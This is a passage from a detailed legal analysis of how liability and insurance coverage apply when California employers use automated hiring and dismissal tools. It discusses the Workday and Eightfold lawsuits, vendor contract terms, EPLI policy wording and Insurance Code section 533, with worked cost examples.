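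SB 947 imposes duties only on employers. A vendor that only supplies scores probably isn't an employer under that law, because it doesn't control anyone's wages, hours or working conditions. An employer that skips the required human check is responsible for that failure, even if the vendor's score was wrong.

### When a vendor becomes an agent

The California Civil Rights Council defines an agent as any person acting on an employer's behalf, directly or indirectly, to "exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer" or do anything else that FEHA regulates. Its examples are recruitment, applicant screening, hiring, promotion, and decisions about pay, benefits or leave, including when an ADS does some or all of the work. An agent also counts as an employer, so applicants can sue it directly.

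Whether the definition covers a vendor depends on what the vendor does for the employer. A vendor whose game turns away 526 of 700 applicants is screening them, while a company that only sells the video-call software for the interviews is not. The definition doesn't make clear whether it covers a vendor whose software summarizes each résumé but leaves the ranking to a recruiter.

An earlier draft, the California Civil Rights Department's *Automated Decision System Regulations Proposed Text* (2024), explicitly named third parties that administer automated systems for employers' hiring decisions as agents. A vendor could argue that the Council deliberately dropped those words. Applicants would reply that the final text still mentions screening by an ADS, and their argument seems stronger when the tool itself rejects people.

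The Council cites *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), a case about a company that ran medical examinations for employers and allegedly asked job applicants intrusive health questions. The California Supreme Court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under FEHA if it has at least five employees and carries out activities that FEHA regulates. The court did not decide whether smaller agents are liable, or how much the employer's control over the agent's actions matters. Vendors are likely to rely on the point about control.

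### The case against Workday

The main test of vendor liability is a federal lawsuit against Workday, a California company whose software many large employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, filed the suit in February 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first let the case proceed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), which describes his allegations.

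Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 on, and every employer rejected him. One of the jobs closely matched work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. He submitted another application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggests that no human read it. Some employers also required personality tests, and he says people with depression tend to do worse on them. He alleges that the tools used information from pymetrics, the vendor whose games Bommasani and colleagues studied.

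Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the federal discrimination laws didn't apply to it.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent. The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination all define an employer to include its agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had handed it the job of rejecting applicants. It made no difference that software did the rejecting. Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of spreadsheet software that an employer uses to sort applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over 40. The spreadsheet company would not be an agent, because its software plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

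Workday argued that the word "agent" serves only to make employers liable for what their agents do. Lin tested this with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without its customers' knowledge. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Under Workday's reading, the vendor wouldn't be liable either, so nobody would be.

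Lin dismissed other parts of the case. She ruled that Workday was not an employment agency because it didn't find candidates for employers; Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also ruled that he had not shown that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, so only his disparate impact claims survived. She dismissed his one FEHA claim, that Workday had aided and abetted discrimination by its customers.

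The ruling settled only that Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim. Lin accepted Mobley's more than 100 rejections as enough to suggest a disparity at that stage. But one man's rejections can't show how the software treats whole groups, so the plaintiffs will need much broader data at trial.

### Workday since 2025

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified the age claims as a collective action, which allows other applicants aged 40 and over to receive notice and join. Workday had objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. As HR Dive reported, Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Preliminary certification doesn't mean the court has found discrimination.

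The plaintiffs then added three more applicants, a federal sex discrimination claim, and new FEHA claims. In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age law lets applicants bring disparate impact claims. She dismissed some of the California claims because the plaintiffs had not connected them to the state, but let the plaintiffs try again.

They succeeded on June 22. Workday argued that FEHA didn't protect people who lived and applied for jobs outside California. Lin rejected this because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. She relied on *Raines* to hold that, if the allegations are true, Workday is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable too (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

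The same ruling allowed a disability claim to proceed from Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. She says the software can use signs such as medical leave as proxies for poor health. Gaps in employment are another alleged proxy, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't obtained permission to add it. She also struck a theory that Workday was liable for using the same procedures to hire its own staff.

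In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the federal age claims, according to Law360's running list of reports on the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. That was the latest reported ruling as of early December 2026. The case is still in the trial court, no appeals court has reviewed the agency ruling, and nobody has proved that the tools discriminate.

The June ruling may matter more than the 2024 one. If an appeals court throws out the federal age claims, applicants across the country could still have age claims under FEHA. A vendor could avoid this by running its tools from another state, but many of the largest vendors are in California.

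### The argument that employers decide

Workday says that its tools don't make hiring decisions, that its customers "maintain full control", and that the software considers only job qualifications. Vendors can make a reasonable case like this because the employer knows what the job requires, often supplies the data that customizes the tool, sets the cutoff, and decides whether anyone reads the applications below it. If the call center chose a cutoff that its vendor had advised against, making the vendor pay for the result would seem unfair.

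The argument is weaker when the software rejects people and nobody reviews the rejections. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that even a recommendation can work much like a decision. Employers also usually can't see how the vendor built its model. If one flaw affects hundreds of employers, only the vendor can notice the pattern and fix it.

Workday's defense also creates a problem for its customers, because an employer with full control over hiring can't blame anyone else for a discriminatory result. A lawyer suing that employer could quote Workday's statements. But an employer and a vendor can both be liable for the same rejection, so Workday could still lose even if it is right about its customers' control.

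### Applicant scores as consumer reports

The plaintiffs in a different lawsuit do not need to prove discrimination. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and another applicant sued Eightfold AI, which scores job applicants for large employers. They filed in a California state court, according to TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), and the case is now in federal court.

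The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's "Match Score" is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 law that covers background checks as well as credit reports. If so, applicants have the right to be notified, to consent and to dispute errors. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) describes the allegation that Eightfold labeled people "team player" or "introvert" before any human saw their applications. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law*, the plaintiffs also say the company scraped personal data on more than a billion workers.

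The National Law Review puts damages at $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation. With one violation for each of the call center's 700 applicants, the total would be $70,000 to $700,000, even if the game had treated every age group equally.

Eightfold denies the allegations. It moved to dismiss the case in April, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), the company added in its July reply that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports. No decision on the motion seems to have been reported by early December.

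Much will probably depend on where the data came from. The comparison with a credit bureau is weak if Eightfold scored only what applicants and employers gave it, but much stronger if it gathered outside information about people and sold employers a judgment based on it. *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Fox Rothschild, also considers the tool's output, and finds the plaintiffs' argument stronger when a tool infers personal qualities rather than just organizing facts such as job titles. Congress did not write the FCRA for one kind of technology, and Eightfold accepts that the law applies to consumer reporting agencies whatever technology they use. This weakens the objection in TechTarget's opinion piece that legislators, not courts, should settle how such an old law applies to AI developers.

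The answer matters to employers because the FCRA imposes duties on them too. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains that an employer must send a notice before it rejects someone because of a consumer report, wait a reasonable time, and then send a second notice. Few employers are likely to do this for a software score, and those that don't could face claims of their own if the plaintiffs win.

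### Contract terms that divide the loss

An employer that pays a discrimination claim can't count on the law to make its vendor share the cost. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that an employer liable under Title VII has no federal right to contribution from another party that was partly responsible. California is generally more willing to divide losses among wrongdoers, but it is unclear how its rules would apply to a hiring vendor. The employer therefore needs to settle in its contract whether the vendor will share the cost.

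In an indemnity clause, one company agrees to cover another's losses from specified claims. Software vendors commonly indemnify customers against claims that the product infringes a patent or copyright, but often not against discrimination claims. Many contracts also require the customer to indemnify the vendor against claims that arise from the customer's own use of the product. An employer that signs such a contract could have to pay for a lawsuit like Mobley's, in which the applicants sued only the vendor.

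A liability cap limits the total the vendor can owe the employer, often to the previous 12 months' fees. Unless the contract makes an exception, the cap also applies to the indemnity, so a generous indemnity may be worth very little. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that companies can't limit their damages for willful injury but can still cap liability for an ordinary breach of contract. Most disputes over a biased tool will involve an ordinary breach. An employer could still argue that a vendor that discriminated as its agent broke the law itself, and that the cap shouldn't protect the vendor.

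In a compliance disclaimer, the customer accepts sole responsibility for using the product lawfully. The disclaimer has no effect on applicants, but it weakens any later claim by the employer that the vendor promised a lawful tool.

Audit rights let an employer test the tool or see the vendor's own test results, and the Workday case shows why an employer should secure them early. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously, but in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that it did not have to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. A customer that wants to use a vendor's tests in its own defense may be refused too, since a vendor that shares privileged material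 can lose the privilege. An employer is safer asking for separate tests on its own applicants that the vendor agrees from the start to disclose.

### Data that only the vendor holds

Two of the employer's legal duties depend on data that may be on a vendor's servers.

If the warehouse's scan records are in a vendor's system, the employer needs the vendor's help to give Dana the data description that SB 947 requires and to have its reviewer check the records before the dismissal. The vendor may also have used data the employer never saw. SB 947 doesn't require vendors to answer customers' questions, so the contract should require answers by a deadline.

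The Council's rule requires employers to keep records for four years, which is longer than many software subscriptions last. Suppose the call center cancels its contract after a year and the vendor deletes customer data 60 days later. Some applicants would still have almost three years to complain. The Council dropped an express record-keeping duty for vendors, but a vendor that is an agent also counts as an employer, so the four-year rule arguably applies to it. The call center would still have to keep its own records.

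The contract should let the employer export the inputs, scores, cutoffs and customization data in a usable form before the vendor deletes them. It should also require the vendor to suspend deletion once the employer reports a complaint.

Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), she found that Workday didn't have enough control over the data to be required to produce it, because its standard agreement gives customers ownership of their content. The plaintiffs may now have to seek the data from the employers, who could have to produce thousands of applications even though they aren't parties to the lawsuit.

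### A $1.5 million claim and a $120,000 cap

Suppose the call center's older applicants sue only the employer, and the settlement and defense together cost $1.5 million. The vendor agreed to indemnify the employer for discrimination claims, but the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or $120,000. The vendor pays that 8% of the loss, and the employer or its insurer pays the other $1.38 million.

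If an EPLI policy covers the claim with a $100,000 retention, the employer pays the first $100,000 and the insurer pays $1.4 million. The vendor's $120,000 then reduces their combined loss. The policy determines which of them gets that money first.

The result changes considerably with the contract:

| Contract term | Vendor pays | Employer or its insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of one year's fees | $120,000 | $1,380,000 |
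| Cap of five years' fees for discrimination claims | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| No cap for discrimination claims | $1,500,000 | $0 |
| No cap, but the vendor pays only for its share of the fault, set at 60% | $900,000 | $600,000 |

Removing the cap for discrimination claims moves the whole loss to the vendor only if the indemnity covers both settlements and defense costs. The employer must also meet the indemnity's conditions, which often include telling the vendor promptly and getting its consent before settling. If the indemnity covers only the vendor's share of the fault, the two companies will probably argue about whether the game or the employer's cutoff caused the disparity.

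The vendor also has to be able to pay. A flaw in one model can lead to claims against many customers at once. If 200 customers each lost $1.5 million, the vendor would owe $300 million. If all it had was a $10 million insurance policy, it could pay each customer $50,000, which is less than the cap in the original contract. An unlimited promise from a small vendor may therefore be worth less than a limited one backed by good insurance.

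### Recovering the money through insurance

An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the employer's right to recover from anyone else who was responsible, which is called subrogation. The insurer gets no better rights than the employer had. If the call center's contract caps the vendor's liability at $120,000, its insurer can recover no more than that under the contract.

Some vendors ask customers to waive subrogation entirely. Many policies allow an employer to sign such a waiver before any loss, but an employer that signs one afterwards could lose its coverage. Underwriters have reason to ask about these terms before they set a price.

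Indemnities that the employer gives the vendor are riskier, because EPLI policies commonly exclude liability that the employer took on by contract and would not otherwise have had. Suppose applicants sue only the vendor, which settles for $500,000 and demands the money from the call center under the indemnity it gave. The call center's insurer could argue that this is a contractual debt rather than an employment claim. The call center would have a good answer if it would have been liable to the applicants anyway, but it would have to prove that liability even though it may never have defended the applicants' case.

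Requiring the vendor to carry insurance helps only if the policy covers the claim. The vendor's EPLI policy is mainly for claims by its own staff and applicants, and the call center's applicants are neither. Its technology errors and omissions policy, which covers failures in its products, may exclude discrimination. Some insurers also exclude any claim connected with AI. In *AI exclusions split the EPL market as hiring bias litigation advances* (Snape, 2026), the broker Lucas Roberts said such wording usually appears in a package's common terms, where it can affect errors and omissions coverage as well as EPLI.

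A certificate of insurance typically lists the policy's limits but not most of its exclusions, so the employer should ask for the policy wording. The employer should also ask whether defense costs reduce the limit. If they do, a vendor that has spent $4 million of a $5 million limit on lawyers has only $1 million left for all its customers.

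## How an employment practices policy responds to a claim

An employer that can't recover a loss from its vendor will turn to its own insurer, and whether that insurer pays depends on the policy's wording. Insurers don't share a common wording. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for the industry, has had an EPLI policy since 1998, but few insurers use it, as Weimer (2022) explained in an article for Minnesota lawyers.

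Two specimen forms, HCC's *Employment Practices Liability Insurance* (2017) and Embroker's *Employment Practices Liability Insurance* (2023), do not mention AI, so under either one a claim over an automated decision has to pass the same tests as any other claim. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, points out that coverage usually depends on how the claimant frames the case, not on the technology. For example, a claim that hiring software crashed is about a faulty product, while a claim that it rejected older applicants is about employment practices.

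### Who is insured and who can claim

HCC insures the company, its owners and directors, and its employees while they are doing their jobs. If Dana, the warehouse worker with the broken scanner, sued a supervisor personally, the supervisor would also be an insured, but the software vendor would not.

The policy also limits who can bring a claim. HCC counts anyone who has filed a job application as an employee, which includes all 246 older applicants whom the call center's game rejected. Embroker also includes "prospective" applicants. The difference could matter if an advertising system never shows a driving job to women. Women who never saw the ad won't have applied, so an insurer using HCC's form could argue that they aren't employees under the policy.

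The HCC policy leaves out leased employees and independent contractors unless the employer has them added. A warehouse that directs a staffing agency's workers may have to have a person check automated decisions about them under SB 947, yet have little or no coverage if one of them sues.

### What counts as a claim

Under HCC's form, a claim can be a written demand for damages, a lawsuit, an arbitration, or a discrimination charge filed with a federal or state agency. It can also be an employee's written request that an agency investigate the employer.

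A letter from Dana's lawyer demanding $80,000 is a claim, even if nobody has sued, but Dana's request for a description of the data behind the dismissal is not. A letter that demanded only Dana's job back could be a claim under Embroker's form, which includes demands for non-monetary relief, but probably not under HCC's.

Some of the Labor Commissioner's investigations may not count as claims under these definitions. HCC's definition excludes any "independent investigation or audit" by an agency. If Dana asks the commissioner in writing to investigate, that request could be a claim. But if the commissioner inspects the warehouse's software without a complaint, the employer probably pays for its own lawyer.

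The Embroker policy includes regulatory proceedings and formal investigations, but only those brought "by or on behalf of" an employee or applicant. The employer would argue that a citation over Dana's dismissal is on Dana's behalf, and the insurer would answer that the $500 penalty wouldn't go to Dana. The employer has the better argument if the commissioner is also trying to get Dana's job and wages back.

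### Which acts the policy covers

The claim must also allege one of the wrongful acts that the policy lists. HCC's form lists discrimination, harassment, retaliation, and other acts, including violations of leave laws, defamation and invasion of privacy. It does not list wrongful dismissal. If Dana sued only because nobody had checked the scanner, an insurer using this form could refuse to defend the case.

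Embroker lists wrongful dismissal, wrongful discipline and "negligent employee evaluation". The last term fits a score that counts time lost to a broken scanner as idleness. Embroker also lists failure to provide or enforce adequate employment policies on these matters, which might cover an employer that never set up a procedure for checking scores.

Both forms list discrimination, but HCC defines it as adverse action "because of" a protected trait. An insurer could argue that this wording covers only disparate treatment, and that nobody at the call center rejected applicants because of their age. That reading would leave the employer with very little coverage, because California law often stops insurers from paying for intentional discrimination. A court would probably reject it, since California courts interpret ambiguous coverage terms in the policyholder's favor. Embroker's form avoids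 the problem by covering discrimination against any status protected by law.

### When the claim has to arrive

EPLI policies are normally claims-made, meaning that a claim falls under the policy in force when it arrives rather than the one in force when the employer made the decision. For a FEHA claim, the two dates can be years apart.

HCC also requires the employer to report the claim no later than 30 days after the policy ends, unless an extended reporting period applies. Employers can easily miss this deadline because the claim may begin well before the lawsuit. Suppose an employee files a discrimination charge in November 2027, the policy ends on December 31, and the employee sues in October 2028. If the employer waits for the lawsuit to tell its insurer, it will miss the deadline by about nine months.

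HCC's policy also doesn't apply if senior managers or the human resources director knew of the "facts or circumstances" behind the claim before the policy began. Suppose the call center's human resources director saw the 0.60 selection ratio in March, the company renewed its policy in July, and the applicants sued in October. The insurer could refuse to pay under the new policy, and the old one would have ended before the claim was made. Read literally, the condition would also exclude claims over almost any dismissal that came before a renewal, since human resources knows about those. A court would probably look for knowledge of something that suggested a claim was coming, and a failed bias test is much closer to that than an ordinary dismissal.

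The employer can protect itself by reporting the ratio in June as a "circumstance". The old policy then applies to any resulting claim made within three years after that policy ends. A FEHA complaint about decisions already made should normally arrive in time. But the report has to describe the likely claimants and damages, so it would be another document that the applicants' lawyers may try to obtain.

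HCC treats claims with a common set of facts as made on the date of the first one. If 30 rejected applicants each sent a demand over the same game, the employer would pay one retention instead of 30. With a $100,000 retention, that would be $100,000 rather than as much as $3 million. But all 30 claims would share a single limit, even if some applicants complained two years later.

### Retention, limit and defense costs

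The retention, which HCC calls a deductible, applies to lawyers' bills as well as settlements, so the employer usually pays it early in the case. HCC halves the deductible if the parties resolve the claim by mediation before anyone starts a lawsuit or other proceeding.

A large retention can leave a small company with little insurance for ordinary claims. According to Araullo's *How AI and new laws are reshaping workplace liability*, Allyson Benda, a broker at CRC Group, said that nearly 20% of claims against companies with fewer than 500 employees cost over $125,000. With a $100,000 retention, an insurer would pay at most $25,000 on any of the other 80% or so.

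Under HCC's form, the insurer recovers its own payments first from any money a vendor pays, so in the call center's $1.5 million claim it would keep all of the vendor's $120,000.

HCC's policy has one limit for all claims first made in a policy period, and defense costs reduce it. The insurer's duty to defend ends once the limit is used up.

Under HCC's policy, the insurer chooses the lawyer but needs the employer's consent to settle. If the employer turns down a settlement that the insurer recommends, the employer pays half of everything the claim costs beyond that point.

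### What counts as loss

The policy pays only for "loss". In HCC's form, loss means compensatory damages, whether from a judgment or a settlement, plus interest and any attorney's fees that a statute makes the employer pay. Embroker's form expressly includes back pay and front pay (compensation for future earnings). Neither form covers fines or penalties, the cost of changing business practices, or amounts an employer owes under wage and hour laws.

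If the Labor Commissioner ordered the warehouse to rehire Dana and pay $36,000 in lost wages, Embroker's definition would include the back pay but not the cost of reinstatement. The insurer would probably still pay nothing, because $36,000 is well below a $100,000 retention.

Small differences in these definitions can be expensive. The city of Whittier paid $3 million to settle with six police officers who said their department had punished them for resisting an arrest quota. One of its insurers, Starr, had promised to pay "damages". In *City of Whittier v. Everest National Insurance Company* (2023), the California Court of Appeal held that "damages" didn't include a settlement reached before any judgment, so Starr owed nothing. Both specimen forms explicitly mention settlements.

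### Punitive damages

Even if a policy promises to pay for something, California law may forbid it. The clearest example is punitive damages.

The main case is the California Supreme Court's *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Transamerica Ins. Co.* (1999). A company had installed a truck's windshield with the wrong sealant, and the driver was thrown through the opening in a crash and paralyzed. He offered to settle within the company's policy limits, but the insurer refused. A jury then awarded him $5.1 million in compensatory damages and $1 million in punitive damages. The company's successor, PPG, argued that the insurer should pay the punitive damages because a settlement would have avoided them.

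The court ruled for the insurer by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that punitive damages exist to punish and deter, and that they would do neither if the wrongdoer could pass them on to an insurer and ultimately to the public.

HCC's form covers punitive damages if the "most favorable applicable jurisdiction" permits that coverage. An employer with operations in several states might use this clause to rely on another state's law. The clause probably won't help an employer whose offices, employees and lawsuit are all in California, and a California court might refuse to apply it anyway.

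Justice Stanley Mosk noted in his dissent that an insurer may still offer a settlement that avoids punitive damages. An employer that falsely claimed that a person reviewed an automated decision therefore has a strong reason to want to settle before trial. Its insurer has less reason to settle early because it won't have to pay any punitive damages awarded at trial.

### Willful acts under section 533

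Section 533 of the Insurance Code bars insurers from paying for a loss caused by the "wilful act of the insured". It applies to every policy, and the parties can't agree to waive it. An act is willful if the employer meant to cause harm, knew that harm was highly likely, or intentionally committed a wrongful act that is inherently harmful. Negligent and reckless acts are not willful under this section.

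Employers intend nearly every dismissal, so section 533 could in theory exclude a large share of the claims EPLI is meant to cover. In *B & E Convalescent Center v. State Compensation Insurance Fund* (1992), a woman over 60 said her employer had dismissed her because of her age, sex and origin, and because she refused to help it fight a union. The court held that dismissing someone for such reasons is always willful, and that the insurer didn't have to defend the case.

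The California Court of Appeal was more cautious in *City of Whittier*. The officers had sued under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the whistleblower statute. The court imagined an employer that consults a lawyer about an unclear rule, concludes in good faith that its instructions are legal, and fires an employee who keeps refusing to follow them. That employer would be liable if a judge later decided the instructions were illegal, but its conduct would be closer to negligence than to willful wrongdoing. Section 533 therefore didn't bar coverage for the settlement, and the court revived the city's claim against its other insurer, Everest.

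This reasoning could matter a great deal under SB 947 because much of that law is unclear. Suppose a reviewer refuses to approve a dismissal without interviewing the supervisor. The employer believes that rechecking the scan records is enough and dismisses the reviewer for insubordination. If a court later sides with the reviewer, the employer has a good argument that it didn't act willfully. It would not have that argument if it had dismissed the reviewer for refusing to approve a score that the employer knew was false.

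Section 533 also treats a company differently from its employees. In *Melugin v. Zurich Canada* (1996), a California Court of Appeal case, two women accused a manager of sex and pregnancy discrimination. The court held that their employer might be liable for the manager's acts without having acted willfully itself, so the insurer had to defend the case. An employer loses this protection if it approved or ratified the manager's acts. The same reasoning should help an employer whose vendor secretly built a biased tool.

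In IA Magazine's *How AI Is Impacting the EPLI Market*, Chris Williams, a manager at Travelers, described claims over AI that automatically removed applicants above a certain age. If the employer chose that age limit, section 533 probably stops its insurer from paying the applicants. If the vendor chose it and the employer didn't know, the employer has a much better case for coverage.

Section 533 restricts what an insurer may pay in settlements and judgments. *California Corner*, a column by the law firm Blank Rome, explains that it does not prohibit the insurer from providing a defense. Defense can be a large part of the cost of a case, so an employer may still benefit a lot from its policy even if it has to pay the settlement itself.

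The policies' own exclusions for intentional wrongdoing apply only after a final court decision. Embroker requires the decision to come in the employee's own case, so a settlement normally prevents the exclusion from applying. HCC also accepts a decision in a separate proceeding, so the insurer could settle with the employee and then try to prove intent in a case against the employer. Section 533 applies regardless of these clauses.

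### How courts treat disparate impact

Disparate impact is the easiest kind of discrimination to insure in California, because courts have treated it as unintentional and outside section 533.

The authority for this is consistent but not conclusive. A federal trial court took this position in *Save Mart Supermarkets v. Underwriters at Lloyd's* (1994), and *Melugin* followed it, but only in deciding whether the insurer had to defend. *City of Whittier* used disparate impact as a comparison in a case about retaliation. The California Supreme Court doesn't appear to have decided the question.

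The call center's insurer could therefore probably pay a settlement with the older applicants. This is less certain if the company calculated the 0.60 ratio in March and kept using the game until September. The insurer could argue that from March on, the company knew harm was highly likely. The company might answer that it believed the game predicted performance, which would have made the disparity lawful. That answer would be more convincing if someone had studied whether the game predicted performance.

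Applicants will often allege both intentional discrimination and unjustified discriminatory effects in one suit. An insurer might then cite a 2023 federal ruling about the United Talent Agency, which Hasan summarizes in *Alleged Willful Conduct Enough to Bar Coverage Under California Insurance Code*. The court held that section 533 also barred coverage for claims that weren't necessarily willful, because they were inseparable from willful ones. But that case was about interference with contracts. A claim that a cutoff had an unjustified effect seems easier to separate from a claim that somebody chose it to exclude older people, since the first needs no proof of motive.

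### Civil penalties

Both specimen forms exclude penalties, so neither policy covers SB 947's $500 penalties. Some employers may try to negotiate coverage for penalties, but California law also restricts such coverage.

Section 533.5 of the California Insurance Code bars insurance for fines, penalties and restitution in criminal cases and in unfair competition or false advertising suits brought by public prosecutors. It also bars coverage for the cost of defending them. According to Horvitz & Levy's *Adir International, LLC v. Starr Indemnity and Liability Co* (2021), a law firm's summary of a federal appeals ruling, one insurer began defending a retailer sued by the attorney general but withdrew after the attorney general accused the insurer of violating the section.

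Section 533.5 doesn't directly apply when a prosecutor sues only under SB 947, because that suit doesn't rely on the unfair competition law. If the prosecutor adds an unfair competition claim, the employer could have to pay for its own defense against that claim.

It is unclear whether California's public policy also forbids insurance for other civil penalties. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Evaluating the Insurability of CCPA Fines Assessed by the California Attorney General* (2020) treats this as an open question for penalties under the state's consumer privacy act. The law firm notes that many cyber policies cover civil fines, often only if the law allows it. An employer worried about penalties under the privacy agency's rules therefore has reason to check its cyber policy as well. Section 533 would still bar payment if the violation was willful.

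### Wage-and-hour exclusions

EPLI policies usually exclude claims under wage and hour laws, or pay only a limited amount to defend them. SB 947 does not concern pay, but it is in the Labor Code with most of California's wage laws, so an insurer may argue that the exclusion applies.

An insurer made a broader version of this argument in *Southern Cal. Pizza Co., LLC v. Certain Underwriters, etc* (2019), a California Court of Appeal case. The policyholder ran more than 250 Pizza Hut and Wing Street restaurants, and its workers sued over Labor Code violations. The trial court read the policy's exclusion for "wage and hour or overtime law(s)" as covering the entire Labor Code. The appeal court reversed, holding that the phrase means laws about how long people work and what they receive for it. The exclusion applied to a claim about missing information on wage statements, but not to a claim that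 drivers had to pay for their own mileage and phones.

SB 947 is more like the mileage rule because it regulates the basis for discipline and dismissal, not hours or pay. The appeal court also noted that the mileage rule was outside the parts of the Labor Code headed "compensation" and "working hours" (sections 200 to 890). SB 947, which starts at section 1520, is also outside them.

Insurers could still argue that a wage and hour exclusion applies, because the commissioner can enforce SB 947 through procedures written for the minimum wage. HCC's exclusion also mentions "books, records, and documentation obligations", which an insurer might stretch to include the post-use notice. The employer would reply that HCC lists these only as examples of wage and hour rules. The employer is probably right, but the dispute could still delay payment. The dispute will be harder to avoid if an employee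 alleges in the same suit that the software miscounted their hours and that the employer dismissed them because of the result.

California generally requires the insurer to defend the whole suit at first, even if only some of the claims are insured. Under *Buss v. Superior Court* (1997), the insurer can later ask the employer to repay costs that relate only to the uninsured claims.

### Layoff, union and privacy exclusions

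Both forms exclude violations of the laws that require advance notice of mass layoffs. SB 951 adds details about AI to the notice required by one of those laws, the Cal/WARN Act, so an employer that leaves them out will almost certainly have no coverage for that failure. Either form should still cover an age discrimination suit over the same layoff, because choosing whom to lay off is a different act from writing the notice.

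The forms differ more on union activity. HCC's form excludes any claim that arises from union organizing. Embroker's has a similar exclusion but makes an exception for retaliation. If an employer used software to find likely organizers and dismissed them, Embroker might at least pay for a defense, while HCC would probably pay nothing.

Neither form has a privacy or biometric exclusion, but some EPLI insurers add one, largely because of class actions under an Illinois law on fingerprints and face scans. An exclusion for violations of biometric privacy laws would not affect most discrimination claims, but an exclusion for any claim "arising out of" the collection of biometric data could also remove coverage for a discrimination suit over software that analyzes applicants' faces in video interviews.

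Without such an exclusion, HCC covers invasion of privacy if the claim arises directly from the employment relationship. Embroker covers it only alongside another listed act, such as discrimination. An employee who sued solely because an employer had used AI to read their emotions would be more likely to trigger HCC's policy than Embroker's. Neither policy would cover AB 1883's own penalties.

### The likely results for California claims

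The results below assume that the employer reported the claim on time and that its policy has no AI exclusion.

| Claim or cost | Likely result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact suit by rejected applicants | Likely covered | Both forms include applicants, and section 533 doesn't reach unintentional discrimination |
| Disparate treatment suit by an employee | Disputed | Both forms list discrimination, but section 533 may bar payment of a settlement or judgment |
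| Wrongful dismissal suit without discrimination | Disputed | Embroker lists wrongful dismissal and HCC doesn't; section 533 may apply |
| Retaliation claim | Disputed | Both forms list retaliation; section 533 may turn on the employer's good faith |
| Defense against a Labor Commissioner citation | Disputed | The definitions of a claim and a wrongful act |
| SB 947 civil penalties | Likely excluded | The definition of loss leaves out penalties |
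| Punitive damages | Likely excluded | Public policy, under *PPG* |
| Cost of an order to change a system | Likely excluded | The definition of loss leaves out changes to business practices |
| Missing AI details in a layoff notice | Likely excluded | The layoff-notice exclusion |

A policy can be worth a lot to the employer even when coverage is disputed. In a disparate treatment suit, for instance, the insurer will often pay for the defense while reserving its right to refuse to pay a settlement.

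### A claim with figures

Suppose a warehouse company dismisses 30 people for low productivity scores without a human check. Several of them are over 40 and sue for age discrimination, arguing that the scores had a disparate impact. The defense costs $350,000 and the case settles for $500,000. The Labor Commissioner also cites the company for 30 violations of SB 947, with penalties of $15,000.

The company's policy has a $100,000 retention and a $1 million limit that includes defense costs. The claim works out as follows:

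1. The insured costs are $350,000 for the defense and $500,000 for the settlement, or $850,000 in total.
2. The company pays the first $100,000, all of it in lawyers' bills.
3. The insurer pays the other $750,000, which leaves $250,000 of the limit.
4. The company also pays the $15,000 in penalties, because the policy excludes them.

The insurer therefore pays $750,000 and the company pays $115,000. Under HCC's form, the remaining $250,000 has to cover every other claim made in the same policy period.

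A few changes to the facts would make this much more expensive for the company:

| What changes | Insurer pays | Company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $750,000 | $115,000 |
| $50,000 of the defense was for the citation, and the policy doesn't cover it | $700,000 | $165,000 |
| The company had refused a recommended $300,000 settlement when the defense had cost $200,000 | $575,000 | $290,000 |
| The case goes to trial, with a $700,000 defense and an $800,000 judgment | $1,000,000 | $515,000 |

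The third case uses HCC's rule on refused settlements. The company refused a settlement that could have ended the claim for $500,000 in total. The claim eventually cost $850,000, and the company pays half of the $350,000 increase, or $175,000, on top of its retention and the penalties.

If the case goes to trial and ends in an $800,000 judgment, the company must pay $400,000 of it because defense costs reduce the policy limit. The insurer spends $600,000 on lawyers after the retention, which leaves only $400,000 for the judgment. If the policy paid defense costs in addition to the limit, the insurer would pay $1.4 million and the company would again pay $115,000.

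A wage-and-hour exclusion could cost the company even more. The pizza company's policy paid up to $250,000 to defend wage-and-hour claims and nothing to settle them. If a suit with the original costs fell entirely within a similar exclusion, and the same retention applied, the insurer would pay $250,000 and the company would pay $615,000.

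## AI exclusions and policies that do not mention AI

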